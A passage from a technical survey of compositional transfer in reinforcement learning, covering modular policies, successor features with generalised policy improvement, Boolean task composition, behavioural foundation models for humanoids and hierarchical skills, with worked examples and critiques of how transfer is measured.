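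The description also shows the agent how tasks break down into parts. It separates four kinds of information about a task, and two tasks with the same digits in one group have something in common. An agent given a task number from 1 to 256 instead would have no basis for acting on a number it had never seen. The modular agent gets even more help, because the description selects its modules and its designers chose which part of the observation each module reads.

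Success on held-out CompoSuite tasks therefore shows that an agent can combine known parts when told which ones to use, but not that it can work out for itself which parts a new task needs.

### Learning modules over a lifetime of tasks

Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton removed some of this help. Their agent faced tasks one after another and, in one version, had to discover which modules each task needed. They used 64 grid-world tasks and 48 robot-arm tasks. Each grid-world task required the agent to reach a target of a given colour, past a given kind of object, using one of four mappings from actions to movements. The robot-arm tasks combined four arms, four objects and three obstacles.

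The method starts by training the first few tasks on separate sets of modules to build a varied stock. For each later task, it tries every combination of existing modules and keeps the one that earns the most reward. It then trains a copy of the chosen modules by ordinary trial and error while the originals stay fixed. It updates the originals only afterwards, using recorded experience from the new task and earlier ones. This protects the shared modules from the poor experience an agent collects early in learning a task.

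In the grid world, agents with this method learned new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch. The modules worked better in untried combinations as the agents completed more tasks. Among the methods that learn tasks in sequence, only the modular ones sped up later learning without forgetting earlier tasks. A competing method with one undivided network also learned quickly but forgot earlier tasks. The modular agents used 86,350 trainable weights, compared with 1,080,320 for all the single-task networks combined. When an agent had to search for its own combination of modules, its score before further training was not strictly zero-shot, because the search uses experience of the new task. The search also grows quickly with the number of modules.

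When PPO started from existing modules in the robot tasks, the policy output extreme actions that its usual random variation barely changed, so it explored too little to improve. This failure had little to do with composition. The researchers changed the training procedure to fix it, but the change often prevented the modules from working on new tasks without further training. The agents still learned faster than single-task agents, so someone who looked only at the zero-shot scores could have wrongly concluded that the modules held nothing reusable.

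### Learning from recorded data

An agent that learns from recorded data does not have to explore. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2024) presents four sets of recordings, each with a million steps for every CompoSuite task. The expert set comes from an agent trained to succeed 90% of the time, the medium set from one that succeeded 30% of the time, and the other two from agents at earlier stages of training. The standard split has 224 training tasks and 32 held-out tasks.

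They tested two ways of learning from the recordings. Imitation (behavioural cloning) trains the network to choose the recorded actions, and implicit Q-learning also learns which recorded actions led to more reward. They ran each with a plain network and a modular one. The table gives success on training tasks, then on held-out tasks.

| Recorded data | Imitation, plain | Imitation, modular | Q-learning, plain | Q-learning, modular |
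|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 224 tasks | 87% / 73% | 97% / 88% | 65% / 68% | 90% / 86% |
| Medium, 224 tasks | 24% / 21% | 28% / 22% | 30% / 24% | 47% / 38% |
| Expert for 76 tasks, near-beginner for 148 | 29% / 7% | 35% / 17% | 18% / 7% | 30% / 18% |
| Expert, 56 tasks, one with the IIWA arm | 95% / 2% | 98% / 11% | 70% / 3% | 95% / 18% |

A plain network with no modules, trained on expert data, solved 73% of the held-out tasks, far more than it could have solved by ignoring an axis. Success on new combinations is therefore not evidence that a network is modular inside. The expert data may have helped, however, because Hussing and colleagues recorded it from a modular agent, so the plain network was imitating behaviour that already had a regular, part-by-part structure.

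In the mixed setting, the 76 expert tasks include all 16 elements in equal proportions. An agent that could separate the elements would learn each one from the expert tasks and apply it to the 148 tasks with poor recordings. Simply reproducing each recording would succeed on about 31% of the training tasks. Plain imitation reached 29% and modular imitation 35%, so neither did much better than copying.

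The last row shows the clearest failure of composition, because three of the four agents had almost mastered their training tasks. The pattern was similar when the rare element was an objective, object or obstacle. Plain networks solved 2% to 11% of the unseen tasks, and modular ones solved 4% to 25%. A network that has seen the IIWA arm in only one task can use the arm's digit as a label for that whole task.

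### Mixing weights and mixing actions

Researchers can also build composition into a network without deciding in advance what each part does. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Efficient Multi-Task and Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Parameter-Compositional Framework*, each task's weights are a mixture of K shared sets of weights, each as large as a whole network:

θ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

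All tasks share the sets φ, and each task has its own short list of mixing numbers w. With three sets and mixing numbers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each weight in the task's policy is 0.6 times the matching weight in the first set, plus 0.3 times that in the second and 0.1 times that in the third. For a new task, the agent learns a new list of mixing numbers and continues to train the shared sets. It collects its first experience by following random mixtures of the old policies instead of taking random actions.

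Sun and colleagues report that this makes learning new robot tasks more efficient. They copy only the policy's weights and retrain the value function because, they say, reusing value functions usually fails. This seems to conflict with the results of Wołczyk and colleagues, who found that the critic was the most useful part to copy. The two findings may be compatible, since that critic helped more when it was given a new output layer. The shared sets change during the new task and none of them corresponds to a nameable skill, so faster learning here is as ambiguous as any other positive transfer score.

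The self-composing policies of Malagón and colleagues mix actions instead. The agent freezes its policy after each task and adds a new module for the next. At every step, each frozen policy outputs an action. The new module computes a weight for each action and takes the weighted average, and a small internal network then adds a correction. If one old policy solves the task, the module can give it nearly all the weight. If none helps, the internal network can override the average and learn from scratch. Malagón and colleagues report that the module finds a useful combination within a few training steps when one exists, and that the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of tasks.

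The weights depend on the current state, so they can change from step to step. However, the module combines whole policies, and averaging their actions does not generally combine their skills. If one policy moves the arm left around an obstacle and another moves it right, the average moves it straight into the obstacle unless the internal network prevents this. The weights make reuse easy to observe, but the evaluation did not test held-out combinations of known parts.

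### Generating practice for unseen tasks

In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) built composition into a model that generates training data, rather than into the policy. Of the 64 CompoSuite tasks that use the IIWA arm, they trained on expert recordings from 14 and tested on 32 of the other 50.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in stages. It generates single steps of experience, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The network splits each step into pieces for the robot, object, obstacle and goal, gives each element its own encoder, and learns how the pieces should influence one another. After training on the 14 tasks, it generates about a million artificial steps for each unseen task. A new policy trains on these steps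 and then attempts the task in the simulator ten times. If its success rate exceeds a threshold, initially 80%, the artificial data are added to the generator's training set and the cycle repeats.

After four rounds, the policies succeeded in about 55% of attempts on the held-out tasks and had solved nearly every task at least once. A modular policy with the hand-built chain, trained directly on the 14 tasks, succeeded about half as often as a policy whose connections were learned. Pham and colleagues also gave a strong conventional method the same recordings and 100,000 practice steps on each held-out task, and it had almost no success. Their own method used about 20,000 steps per task.

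Trial runs on the held-out tasks decided which artificial data to keep, so the 55% is not a pure zero-shot score. It also counts the best policy found for each task, which favours lucky runs, although the average also rose from round to round. The policies themselves need not be modular, because the recombination took place in the generator and each policy learned a single task from data made for it.

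The generator learned different connections from those engineers had chosen. In the hand-built chain, the robot module comes last, so the other modules have no information about the arm. In the learned network, every piece drew most heavily on information about the robot, followed by the goal, the object and the obstacle. Pham and colleagues suggest that generating data may need different computations from choosing actions. Engineers still chose how to split the data into pieces, and a similar network that split it into arbitrary blocks performed worst of all the generators.

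This built-in structure seems most valuable when the agent has seen few combinations. A generator without it came within 15% of the return from real data when trained on more than 182 of the 256 tasks, but fell far short with 56. With 56 tasks, the compositional generator was still ahead, by a slightly smaller margin than in the IIWA experiment.

### World models that learn tasks in sequence

The latest benchmark tests whether an agent can reuse a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, while it learns one task after another. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out that every task in earlier sequences brought something new, so a good score did not separate reuse from quick learning. Each of their six sequences ends with a task that combines parts of the earlier ones. In one, a robot arm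 moves a cube from a red bin to a blue one, then from yellow to blue, then from red to purple, and finally from yellow to purple.

Forward transfer was measured only on the final task. From one task to the next, the agent kept only its encoder and its model of how the world changes, while its policy, value function and reward predictor were reset. A head start therefore can't come from an old policy or value estimates, though it may come from features learned on earlier tasks.

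The sequences also separate two kinds of novelty. Some recombine actions in a familiar scene, some repeat the same action on new combinations of objects, and some change both. The table shows averages across four methods of learning in sequence, where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch.

| World model | New actions | New objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 21.6 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
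| TD-MPC2 | 16.8 | −1.9 | 1.5 |

TD-MPC2 got almost no benefit when the visual combination was new. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to DreamerV3's training, which makes it reconstruct the whole scene and so keep details that the current task does not need.

They then tested a modular world model against TD-MPC2, the most similar model without modules. For each task, the modular model gains three new "experts", small networks that predict how the world changes. The old experts stay frozen, and a router learns how much weight to give each expert. With an image encoder pretrained on demonstrations of all the tasks and then frozen, the modular model scored 36.2 for forward transfer, against 38.1 for TD-MPC2. Forgetting of earlier tasks was 3.9 for the modular model and 35.0 for TD-MPC2. The modules reduced forgetting but did not increase reuse. Without this encoder, whose pretraining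 included the final task, the two models performed about equally.

Because the experts are separate, Zhou and colleagues could also change how they were combined after training. The old experts alone kept nearly the full score on the final task of the bin sequence, and a substantial part of it in a reaching sequence and in one that ended with putting a cube in a drawer. The new experts alone did poorly, as did all the experts with equal weights. This comes closer than a transfer score to showing that the same learned piece works in two tasks, but it covers the model's predictions about the world rather than a procedure for acting. The new experts had also trained alongside the old ones, so their poor result doesn't show that they couldn't have learned the task by themselves.

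The router's weights matched the known overlap between tasks in some sequences. On the third task of the bin sequence, for example, the router raised the weight of experts from an overlapping task to 1.2 times its earlier level and cut the weight of experts from a non-overlapping task to 0.57 times. The weights did not show this pattern in the three sequences whose final task requires several actions in order, such as opening a drawer before putting a cube inside. The router sets its weights once for each task, so it cannot weight one group of experts more heavily while the drawer is opening and another while the cube goes in.

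## Combining old policies through their value estimates

With most methods, researchers must work out afterwards what an agent carried over from one task to the next. One family of methods makes this easier because the transferred knowledge has a known form. For each old policy, the agent stores a prediction of what would happen if it followed that policy again. When the rewards change, it uses these predictions to estimate how much reward each old policy would now earn, and uses the results to choose its actions.

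### Separating events from their worth

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that share one environment and differ only in their rewards. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ describe what happened in a step, and the task weights w give the worth of each event in the current task. These weights are separate from those of a neural network. Suppose a robot can pick up coffee and mail in an office. φ is (1, 0) in a step where it picks up coffee, (0, 1) in a step where it picks up mail, and (0, 0) otherwise. If only coffee counts, w is (1, 0). If the robot should also avoid picking up mail, w could be (1, −1).

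The copied critic contributed the most transfer in the robot-arm experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, but a critic's estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, mixes up where the policy leads and what the old task paid for getting there. Successor features keep the two apart. They are the discounted sum of the features that will follow under the policy, on average:

ψ(s, a) = φ now + γ × φ one step later + γ² × φ two steps later + …

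The task weights are the same at every step, so multiplying this sum by w gives the discounted sum of rewards:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

A robot that has learned ψ for its coffee policy can therefore use two multiplications and an addition to calculate how well that policy would do on a mail task. It learns ψ by the same rule as ordinary values, with each feature in place of the reward, so it has one value function for coffee and another for mail. For a new task, it only needs to find w, the weights that best predict the observed rewards from the features. This is a regression problem, which is much easier than reinforcement learning. The idea extends Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts future visits to each state.

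### Two old policies and a new task

Suppose the robot learned policy 1 for coffee alone and policy 2 for mail alone. In the new task, coffee and mail are each worth 1, so the task weights are (1, 1). In its current state, the robot can take action a or action b. The table gives ψ for each action and policy, and the resulting value under the new weights.

| Action now, policy afterwards | Coffee | Mail | Value |
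|---|---|---|---|
| a, then policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| b, then policy 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| a, then policy 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b, then policy 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With generalised policy improvement (GPI), an agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. Here that action is b, with a value of 1.1. If mail were worth only 0.5, the highest value would be 0.95, for taking a and then following policy 1, so the robot would take a.

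The value of 1.1 assumes that the robot follows policy 2 from then on, but the robot repeats the comparison at every step. Once it has the mail, policy 1 may have the higher value, in which case the robot will head for the coffee. If policy 1 is the best possible policy for coffee, the most coffee the robot can get after b is 0.3. By switching policies at the right moment, it could therefore earn up to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, more than either old policy would earn alone. By the same reasoning, no policy can earn more than 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 after a, so b is at least as good a choice.

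An engineer can also record which stored policy supplied the winning value at each step, or delete a policy and see what changes.

### What the guarantee covers

Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent using generalized policy improvement (GPI) does at least as well from every state as the best of its stored policies, provided that its value estimates are exact. The proof starts with an agent that uses GPI for one step and then follows a single stored policy. At that first step, the agent can always take the action that the best stored policy would take, so it does at least as well as that policy. The same argument applies at every later step, so continuing to use GPI never lowers the expected total reward.

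If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the agent may fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε / (1 − γ). A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new task:

shortfall ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest old task weights + ε)

φ_max is the largest size that φ can have. The reasoning is that if two tasks pay nearly the same for every step, a policy that is best for one of them must be nearly best for the other, and GPI does no worse than that policy.

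The bound is usually too loose to be useful in practice. In the coffee and mail example, the new task weights (1, 1) are at distance 1 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With γ = 0.95 and exact estimates, the bound on the shortfall is 2 / 0.05 × 1 = 40, although the total reward for one coffee and one letter is at most 2. The bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if an old task's weights are within 0.0025 of the new ones. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well GPI works on tasks that are not almost identical to old ones.

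### Four rooms and a robot arm

In Barreto and colleagues' first experiment, an agent moved through four connected rooms containing 12 objects in three classes. It picked up objects by passing over them, and the episode ended when it reached a goal in the farthest room. The researchers trained agents on 250 tasks in sequence, drawing new rewards for the three classes at random between −1 and 1 every 20,000 steps. One agent learned each task from scratch. A second sometimes followed an old policy that had scored well on the current task, and its average return was about twice that of the first. The agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of the second.

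This advantage might have come from splitting the value function into events and rewards rather than from reusing old policies. To test this, the researchers turned GPI off, so the agent kept only the successor features of its latest policy. This version started ahead of the policy-reuse agent, but the two eventually performed equally well. With GPI on, the agent stayed ahead throughout. This comparison is better evidence of reuse than a transfer score because the versions with and without GPI differed only in whether the agent could choose among its old policies.

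The agent also worked with imperfect features. In one version it learned the features from the first 20 tasks instead of being given them, and it reached good performance sooner than with exact features. Irrelevant features and random noise reduced its performance, but only gradually.

The second experiment used a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on four of them. While it practised one, its performance also improved on the other eleven, including the eight it never trained on. The features helped a great deal, because they were based on the distances to all 12 targets. The agent therefore learned to predict its distance from the test targets throughout training, so the experiment tests only whether it could turn these predictions into movements.

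### Past rewards as features

Engineers do not usually have a list of relevant events, so a network may have to learn the features φ. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, found that training was unstable when a network learned φ and the successor features ψ together. Every change to φ changes what ψ has to predict, and ψ determines the agent's behaviour and therefore the data used to learn φ.

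One solution is to use the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. Suppose one base task rewards the agent for bringing coffee and another rewards it for bringing coffee and mail. A task that rewards only mail has a reward equal to the second minus the first, so it needs no separate mail feature. The successor features then become ordinary value estimates, one for each old policy on each base task, and the agent can learn them from actual rewards.

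They tested this in a three-dimensional room with four types of object, which the agent saw only as images from its own viewpoint. Each task assigned a reward to each type. After training on base tasks with only positive rewards, the agent performed well on new tasks almost at once, including tasks where it had to avoid certain objects. For each new task, it learned only a short list of weights instead of a new policy.

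Two of the comparison agents started with the same visual and memory layers, either frozen or fine-tuned, but had to learn a new value function. They needed much more practice than the agent that relied only on old policies, so those layers alone do not explain its head start. On some tasks they eventually matched or overtook it. A version that also learned a new policy for each task, using GPI to collect its experience, did best on nearly all tasks.

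### And, or, not

Other researchers combine tasks with logic instead of weighted sums. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) trained an agent to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, or anything blue or square, without further training.

The agent learns a separate value for every goal, with a large penalty for ending up at a different one. An ordinary value function is not enough for combining tasks because it reflects only the best goal for one task, which for "blue" may be a nearby blue circle. To combine two tasks with "or", the agent takes the higher of their values for each goal, and for "and" it takes the lower. For "not", it adds the values from a task in which every goal counts as a success and a task in which none does, then subtracts the original task's value.

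Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 for reaching a wanted object and −0.1 for an unwanted one, and each step subtracts 0.1. A blue circle three steps away has a value of 1.7 in the blue task and −0.4 in the square task, so its value for "blue and square" is the lower of the two, −0.4. A blue square ten steps away has a value of 1.0 in both tasks, so the agent passes the circle and goes to the square.

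The proof requires that all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, that actions have predictable results, and that the tasks differ only in their rewards at the goals. The full logic also requires each goal to have one of only two possible rewards. Under these conditions, two base tasks in a four-room world were enough to solve 16 tasks.

There are also exactly 16 ways to choose a subset of four rooms, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, proved that the agent needs only two value functions, one for the task in which every goal counts and one for the task in which none does. For any other task, it looks up each goal in one or the other. In their experiments, training on more base tasks never improved final performance. The agent reuses its knowledge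 of how to reach each goal, and the logic only selects the goals.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that breaking their assumptions made little difference in practice. The 2026 study found that the effect depends on how unpredictable the environment is. Its agents navigated among 16 goals while some of their moves went in a random direction. Their return was close to the best possible when these slips were rare and fell further below it as slips became more common. When outcomes are random, the best route to "A or B" may run between the two goals, so that a slip either way still leads to a goal, even though that route is not the best way to reach either one alone. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed a case in which every possible set of goals requires a different action.

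A network can also learn to combine skills instead of using a formula. Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Skills*, trained separate networks to collect or evade objects of three colours, froze them, and trained a small layer to combine their internal activity. On held-out combinations of a familiar type, the agent earned an average reward of 0.45 for "collect blue while evading green" and 0.79 for "collect red or blue" before any further training. On the harder task of collecting red while evading both other colours, it earned 0.01.

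### Humanoid robots

Storing separate successor features for every old policy becomes impractical as the policies multiply. More recent methods train one network for a whole family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers z. The most prominent are forward-backward models, which learn their own features without any rewards. For each policy in the family, such a model predicts how much time the agent will spend in each future state, using a product of two learned functions, F(s, a, z) · B(s′). Given a new reward, the agent computes

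z = average of r(s) × B(s) over a sample of states

and runs the policy for that z. There is no longer a choice among stored policies at each step. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a comparison from 2023 found that these models did better than other successor-feature methods in a wider range of settings.

The largest tests use human-like bodies. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a simulated humanoid without task rewards, while encouraging it to move like the people in about 29 hours of motion recordings. They tested it on 45 rewards for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. It achieved 61% of the performance of agents trained from scratch on each reward, and a version with over ten times as many weights achieved 72%.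 Finding z and running the policy took about 12 seconds. Human judges found that the model and the agents trained on each reward performed the intended behaviour about equally often.

Removing the model's own value estimates from the policy's training made it worse both at earning rewards and at following recorded movements, so the model was not just imitating the recordings. Still, these scores are weaker evidence of recombination than a test on held-out combinations, because the model practised with many values of z during training, and some test rewards called for movements similar to the recordings.

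In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the same kind on a real robot, the Unitree G1. Because z is an average of rewards, the z for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their z values. This is the coffee and mail example on a larger scale. Adding a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms made the robot do both at once. The researchers showed a few such examples but did not measure how often combining rewards worked.

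Their model was more reliable at following movements than at maximising rewards. The version for the real robot, which had trained under varied physics with limited sensors, was 2.5% worse at following movements and 25.9% worse on rewards than an idealised version in a simulator. On the reward for standing still, it occasionally did very badly, depending on which sample of states the researchers had used to compute z.

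### When old values mislead

The most basic limitation is that the features have to express the new reward. If the robot should fetch either coffee or mail but not both, no pair of task weights can express this, because the reward for fetching both is always the sum of the separate rewards. The 2018 study extends the guarantee to such tasks by adding a term for the gap between the true reward and the nearest one that the features can express. In one test, the researchers chose base tasks that did not distinguish between two types of object, which harmed transfer on some tasks but usually made little difference. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward models can in theory represent any reward function. However, *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that they cannot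 handle goals that are not a sum of rewards over steps, such as exploring as widely as possible.

Successor features also become wrong when the environment changes. If someone locks the door to the coffee machine, ψ₁ still predicts 0.9 for coffee. Nikulski and Jonsson (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, derived a guarantee for GPI that weakens as the new dynamics differ more from the old, and tested their method in grid worlds. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) adds that the method assumes a single decision-maker. When several agents switch policies at once, each one's predictions are out of date because they are based on the others' old policies.

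Li and colleagues show the effect of changed dynamics on a real robot. They attached a 4 kg weight to its torso and had it stand on one leg, and it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. After they searched for a better z, the robot kept its balance for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights. The model already contained a policy that could handle the load, but the original calculation had chosen a different one.

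Estimation errors are a particular problem for GPI because it always picks the highest value. If the robot estimated the mail it would get after a under policy 1 as 0.25 instead of 0.1, its estimated value for a under that policy would rise to 1.15 and the robot would wrongly take a. Each additional stored policy adds another chance that the highest value is an overestimate. The 2016 agent reduced this risk by continuing to train the successor features of whichever old policy had given the highest value.

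Finally, good features and exact estimates do not help if no old policy does anything useful. Barreto and colleagues give the example of base tasks that all penalise picking up objects. The rewards for these tasks can express any task in that world, but the best policy for each is to stand still. Given a task that rewards picking up objects, GPI would compare the possible first steps, assuming the agent stands still afterwards, so the agent would collect only objects within one step.

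The same thing happens with the held-out combination of fetching a key and opening a chest. Suppose one old policy fetches the key and then stops, while another learned to open the chest with the key already in hand. The new task rewards only opening the chest. The key policy never opens it, so its value is zero, and the chest policy's value is also zero as long as the agent has no key. Unless the agent is one step from the key, every action has a value of zero, even though running the two policies in sequence would solve the task. A designer could add a reward for picking up the key, but would then be telling the agent that the chest requires it.

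## Skills performed one after another

An agent with one policy for fetching a key and another for opening a chest must run them in order, but comparing their value estimates does not lead it to do so. Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses this by treating each skill as one long action that another policy can choose. The same stored skill then runs in every task, but much of the measured benefit has come from better exploration rather than reuse, and stored skills often fail when they have to start where another skill stopped.

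### Options

Klissarov and colleagues use the standard formal definition of such a skill, the option. An option has a start set (the states in which it may begin), a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. The option "fetch the key" might start anywhere with a clear path to the key and stop as soon as the agent has it. "Open the chest" could start only with the key in hand. The second option can always follow the first if every state in which the first stops is in the second's start set.

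A higher policy chooses an option, lets it run until it stops, and chooses again. This shortens the path along which value has to travel. Suppose the key is 15 steps away and the chest 25 steps beyond it. With the one-step rule, the value of opening the chest spreads back one state at a time, so it may take dozens of repetitions to reach the starting point. With options, the agent makes only two decisions. If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

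discounted reward collected along the way + γᵏV(s′)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, having the key at this distance from the chest is worth 0.78. Fetching the key takes 15 steps and earns no reward itself, so choosing that option at the start is worth 0.99¹⁵ × 0.78, or about 0.67. A single update carries this value back across all 15 steps.

Options are never necessary, because some policy that chooses single actions is always at least as good. Limiting an agent to a fixed set of options can rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering good options can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent will face many tasks. Researchers often simplify the definition by letting every option start in any state, or by stopping each one after a fixed number of steps.

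### Why hierarchy helped in four tasks

By 2019, agents with two levels had solved simulated robot tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They studied two designs in which the higher policy makes a new choice every ten steps. In one, it picks one of several lower policies, as with options. In the other, it sets a goal, such as a position to move to, and a single lower policy earns reward for getting close to it.

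They tested four hypotheses, which combine two features of high-level actions with two stages of learning.

| | Training | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| High-level actions last longer | Episodes are effectively shorter, so rewards spread back faster | Keeping to one course for several steps takes the agent further than random steps |
| High-level actions mean more | It is easier to learn the value of "move left" than of a set of joint forces | Trying random destinations is more useful than trying random joint forces |

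The tasks used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Depending on the task, it had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or push a small block to a target in a maze.

The first experiment varied how long a high-level action lasted, separately for training and for exploration. In training, any length above one step worked about equally well. In exploration, longer actions helped on three of the four tasks. But an agent that set a new goal at every step still made far more progress than an ordinary agent, so action length could not explain the whole difference.

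The second experiment tested whether an ordinary agent, with a single policy and value function, could benefit from the exploration of a hierarchical one. This "shadow" agent learned from a mixture of its own experience (70%) and that of a two-level agent (30%). It performed about as well as the two-level agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided that its value updates summed the rewards over several steps. An ordinary agent that used these multi-step updates without the shared experience made almost no progress.

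Nachum and colleagues replaced the hierarchy with simpler ways of exploring. In one method, two ordinary agents took turns acting for several steps at a time, one trained to earn the task's reward and the other to reach random goals. In the other, five ordinary agents, all trained on the task's reward, took turns at random. Each method matched the two-level agent on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. Keeping the policies in separate networks also mattered, however, since performance always dropped when the researchers merged them into one.

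These experiments do not show whether hierarchy helps an agent carry skills to a new task. Each agent learned both levels from scratch on the task it was tested on, and Nachum and colleagues list transfer as a possible benefit that they did not evaluate. They also studied only a few designs and supplied the form of the goals themselves. Still, given their result, a two-level agent that learns its second task quickly may have used its lower policy only to explore more widely.

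More recent work supports the exploration account in some settings but not in all. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues trained a two-level agent on the dungeon game *NetHack*. Its higher policy chose how to weight several reward functions, and the weighted sum directed the lower policy. They too attribute the benefit of the hierarchy to exploration rather than long-term reasoning. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), however, found that hierarchical policies substantially improved learning from recorded data, where the agent collects no experience and so cannot gain from exploring. Its explanation is that the best action for reaching a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, so it is often much simpler to learn one policy that picks a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it.

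### Sequencing stored skills

Vezzani and colleagues tested hierarchy as a way to transfer skills, using a scheduler that runs frozen skills to collect data for a new policy. At each decision, the scheduler chooses a skill and how many steps to run it for. In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block, stack it on another, build a pyramid and stack three blocks, with the skills from easier tasks available for harder ones. The arm received almost no reward until it completed a task.

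Given the same skills, the other transfer methods failed to learn any of the stacking tasks. These methods included fine-tuning the skills, mixing them with a new component, and penalising the new policy for departing from them. When the researchers supplied a single, nearly perfect skill, every method learned to stack two blocks. With several imperfect skills, only the scheduler did, and it also failed if it had to choose a skill at every step. The agent needed to run each skill long enough to reach a useful state, which again suggests that exploration was important.

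The agent learned nothing when it had only irrelevant skills, such as reaching for the wrong block. On the hardest task, adding skills made the agent perform worse, probably because the scheduler had more sequences to search.

The new policy eventually outperformed the scheduler, even when the scheduler could use the new policy as one of its skills. Early in training, the scheduler mostly chose "reach green" and "close fingers", which the task required. Later it increasingly chose the new policy, until it used that more than any other skill. The old skills were essential for finding a solution, but the finished policy ran without them. In terms of the three conditions for reuse, the same learned pieces therefore played a causal role in learning the second task but not in performing it. The new network may contain something that works like the old grasping skill, but the experiments did not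 test for this.

### When two tasks share a subtask

All of this assumes that the new task shares a part with an old one. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to check this, based on work they did between 2018 and 2021. They first list the outcomes that matter in a family of tasks, such as gaining a key or opening a door. They then treat two states as equivalent if every possible sequence of actions leads, on average, to the same sequence of outcomes from both. The states can belong to different tasks, as long as the available actions are the same.

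Suppose the door and chest mazes have identical walls, and the agent is five steps from the key in both. From this position, opening the door takes at least 20 steps and opening the chest at least 30. With fewer than 20 actions, the only possible outcome is picking up the key, so the predictions are the same in both mazes. Longer sequences can open the door in one maze but not in the other, so the two states are no longer equivalent. Whether the tasks share the subtask "fetch the key" therefore depends on the length of the action sequences compared.

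Vereecken and colleagues proved that the best policy for one state carries over to an equivalent state in another task if a fixed plan does as well as reacting to events, as it does in an environment without randomness. With randomness, the policy may not carry over. They constructed a case in which a policy optimal in the first task earned 1 in the second, where the best possible result was 2.

Whole tasks rarely match, but parts of them often do. In one example, three grid worlds have no equivalent states, but two of them contain the same corridor, and every state in it matches when only the corridor is compared. The researchers used shorter predictions, which ignore distant differences, in place of a formal definition of a "common subtask", and learned options that depended only on these predictions.

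The researchers tested the options in small grid worlds where an agent gathers materials and makes a hammer. An agent with options learned from other tasks was faster than one without. Predictions three steps ahead worked best. Those four steps ahead did worse, probably because they distinguished more situations and so required more data. A second set of tasks had keys and locked rooms. In tasks with up to five rooms, options learned in two-room tasks were almost as useful as options learned in the larger tasks. The researchers supplied perfect predictions of the outcomes, which a real agent would have to learn.

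To see whether the options did different jobs, the researchers compared 100 training runs that ended with the agent making the hammer in the same order. Nearly 60 runs began with the same option, and other options dominated later stages, so the skills were specialised. But when they repeated the search for options, they found quite different ones that also accounted for the recorded behaviour. A task can therefore be divided into skills in several workable ways, much as a small network can contain many circuits that explain its behaviour.

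These options have no start set, so the higher policy may choose any of them in any state and has to learn when each is useful.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose an agent fetches the key in 90% of tests and opens the chest in 90% of separate tests. One would expect it to do both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attempts. This calculation assumes that opening the chest works equally well from wherever the first skill ends. If every separate test began with the agent facing the chest, but fetching the key leaves it in a far corner, it might open the chest only 30% of the time from there. The chain would then succeed in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of attempts. In general,

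success of the chain = success of the first skill × success of the second from the states where the first one ends

An engineer may declare that the skill "open the chest" can start in any state where the agent holds the key. But a learned policy is reliable only in states similar to those it was trained on, so its real start set may be a small part of the declared one. Testing each skill by itself does not reveal this if the tests start from the same states as the training.

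### RoboCombine

In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RoboCombine, a benchmark for robot arms, to measure the problem. They tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so exploration plays no part in the results.

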